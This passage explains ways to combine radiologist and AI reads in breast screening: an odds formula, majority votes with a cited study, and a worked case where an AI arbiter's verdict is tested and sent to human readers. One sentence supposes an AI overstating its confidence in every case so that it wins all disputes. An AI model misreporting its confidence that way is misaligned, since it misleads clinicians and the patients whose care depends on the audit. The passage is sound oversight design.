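Some services may not need an arbiter at all. If the human and the AI each state how confident they are, a formula can combine them. Suppose that yes and no are equally common and that the two err independently. The odds then multiply. A human who is 80% sure of "no" gives odds of 1 to 4 for "yes", and an AI that is 95% sure of "yes" gives 19 to 1. Together they give 19 to 4, or about an 83% chance of "yes". (For a rare disease, the formula also has to account for how rare it is.)

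When the two disagree, this means siding with whoever is more confident. In the worked example, suppose the human is right on 97% of the half of cases they find clear and 73% of the rest, averaging 85%. The AI is right on 98% of its own clear half and 82% of the rest, averaging 90%. If the two halves are unrelated, the four combinations of clear and unclear are equally common. If both parties also know how reliable they are, final accuracy is the average of 98%, 97%, 98% and 82%, or 93.8%. That is slightly better than the biased arbiter's 93.6% and close to the even-handed arbiter's 94.1%.

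The method works only if stated confidence is reliable. If the AI reported 98% confidence in every case, it would win every dispute, and accuracy would fall to 90%. The hospital therefore has to check stated confidence against outcomes, just as it would have to check an arbiter.

Another option is to add more people to the group. In the worked example, adding a second human as accurate as the first and taking a majority vote among the two humans and the AI gives 95.2% accuracy if all errors are independent. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, largely because people and models made different mistakes. Written cases leave out much of real practice, but the result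 is encouraging because an arbiter model similar to the AI it judges tends to make the same mistakes.

An arbiter that examines the scans can supply an answer that no reader gave, which neither method can do. An arbiter that sees only the two reports lacks most of that advantage, so a hospital should keep it only if it beats the confidence formula on contested cases where the correct answer has been verified.

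### One scan report, start to finish

Suppose the radiologist and the AI have both completed the service's form for the 58-year-old woman. The radiologist's entry reads: "Small asymmetry, upper outer left breast. Unchanged since last mammogram. Routine screening." The AI's reads: "Small asymmetry, upper outer left breast. Earlier images not analysed. Recall." The shared form shows that both readers saw the same patch, which the original reports didn't show.

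The arbiter comes from a different developer than the AI and has passed the hospital's tests. It first receives the current and earlier images without either form, and gives the left breast a 3 on the London scale of 1 to 5, which means recall. It then sees the two forms, labelled only "Reader 1" and "Reader 2", and decides to clear the patient. It makes the same decision when the forms are shown in reverse order.

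So the order made no difference, but reading the forms changed the arbiter's verdict. Its notes give one reason, that the patch is unchanged. In a new conversation, the arbiter receives only the two sets of images and has to say whether the patch is unchanged. It answers that it cannot compare the sizes, because the earlier images show the breast at a slightly different angle, with the patch at the very edge. Since the verdict had no other reason behind it, the arbiter changes it to "cannot tell".

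Under the service's rules, the failed check alone would send the case to a person. Two experienced readers look at the images before seeing any earlier opinions. They can't rule out growth either, so they recall her for further imaging. It shows overlapping normal tissue, and she goes home.

The radiologist was probably right, and the procedure has put the woman through an anxious week. The auditors record the case as deferred, so it will not count toward s or t, but they keep the arbiter's provisional verdict to check later whether the rules are sending the right cases to people. The case becomes a human-right case only if another mammogram, at least two years after the first, is also normal.
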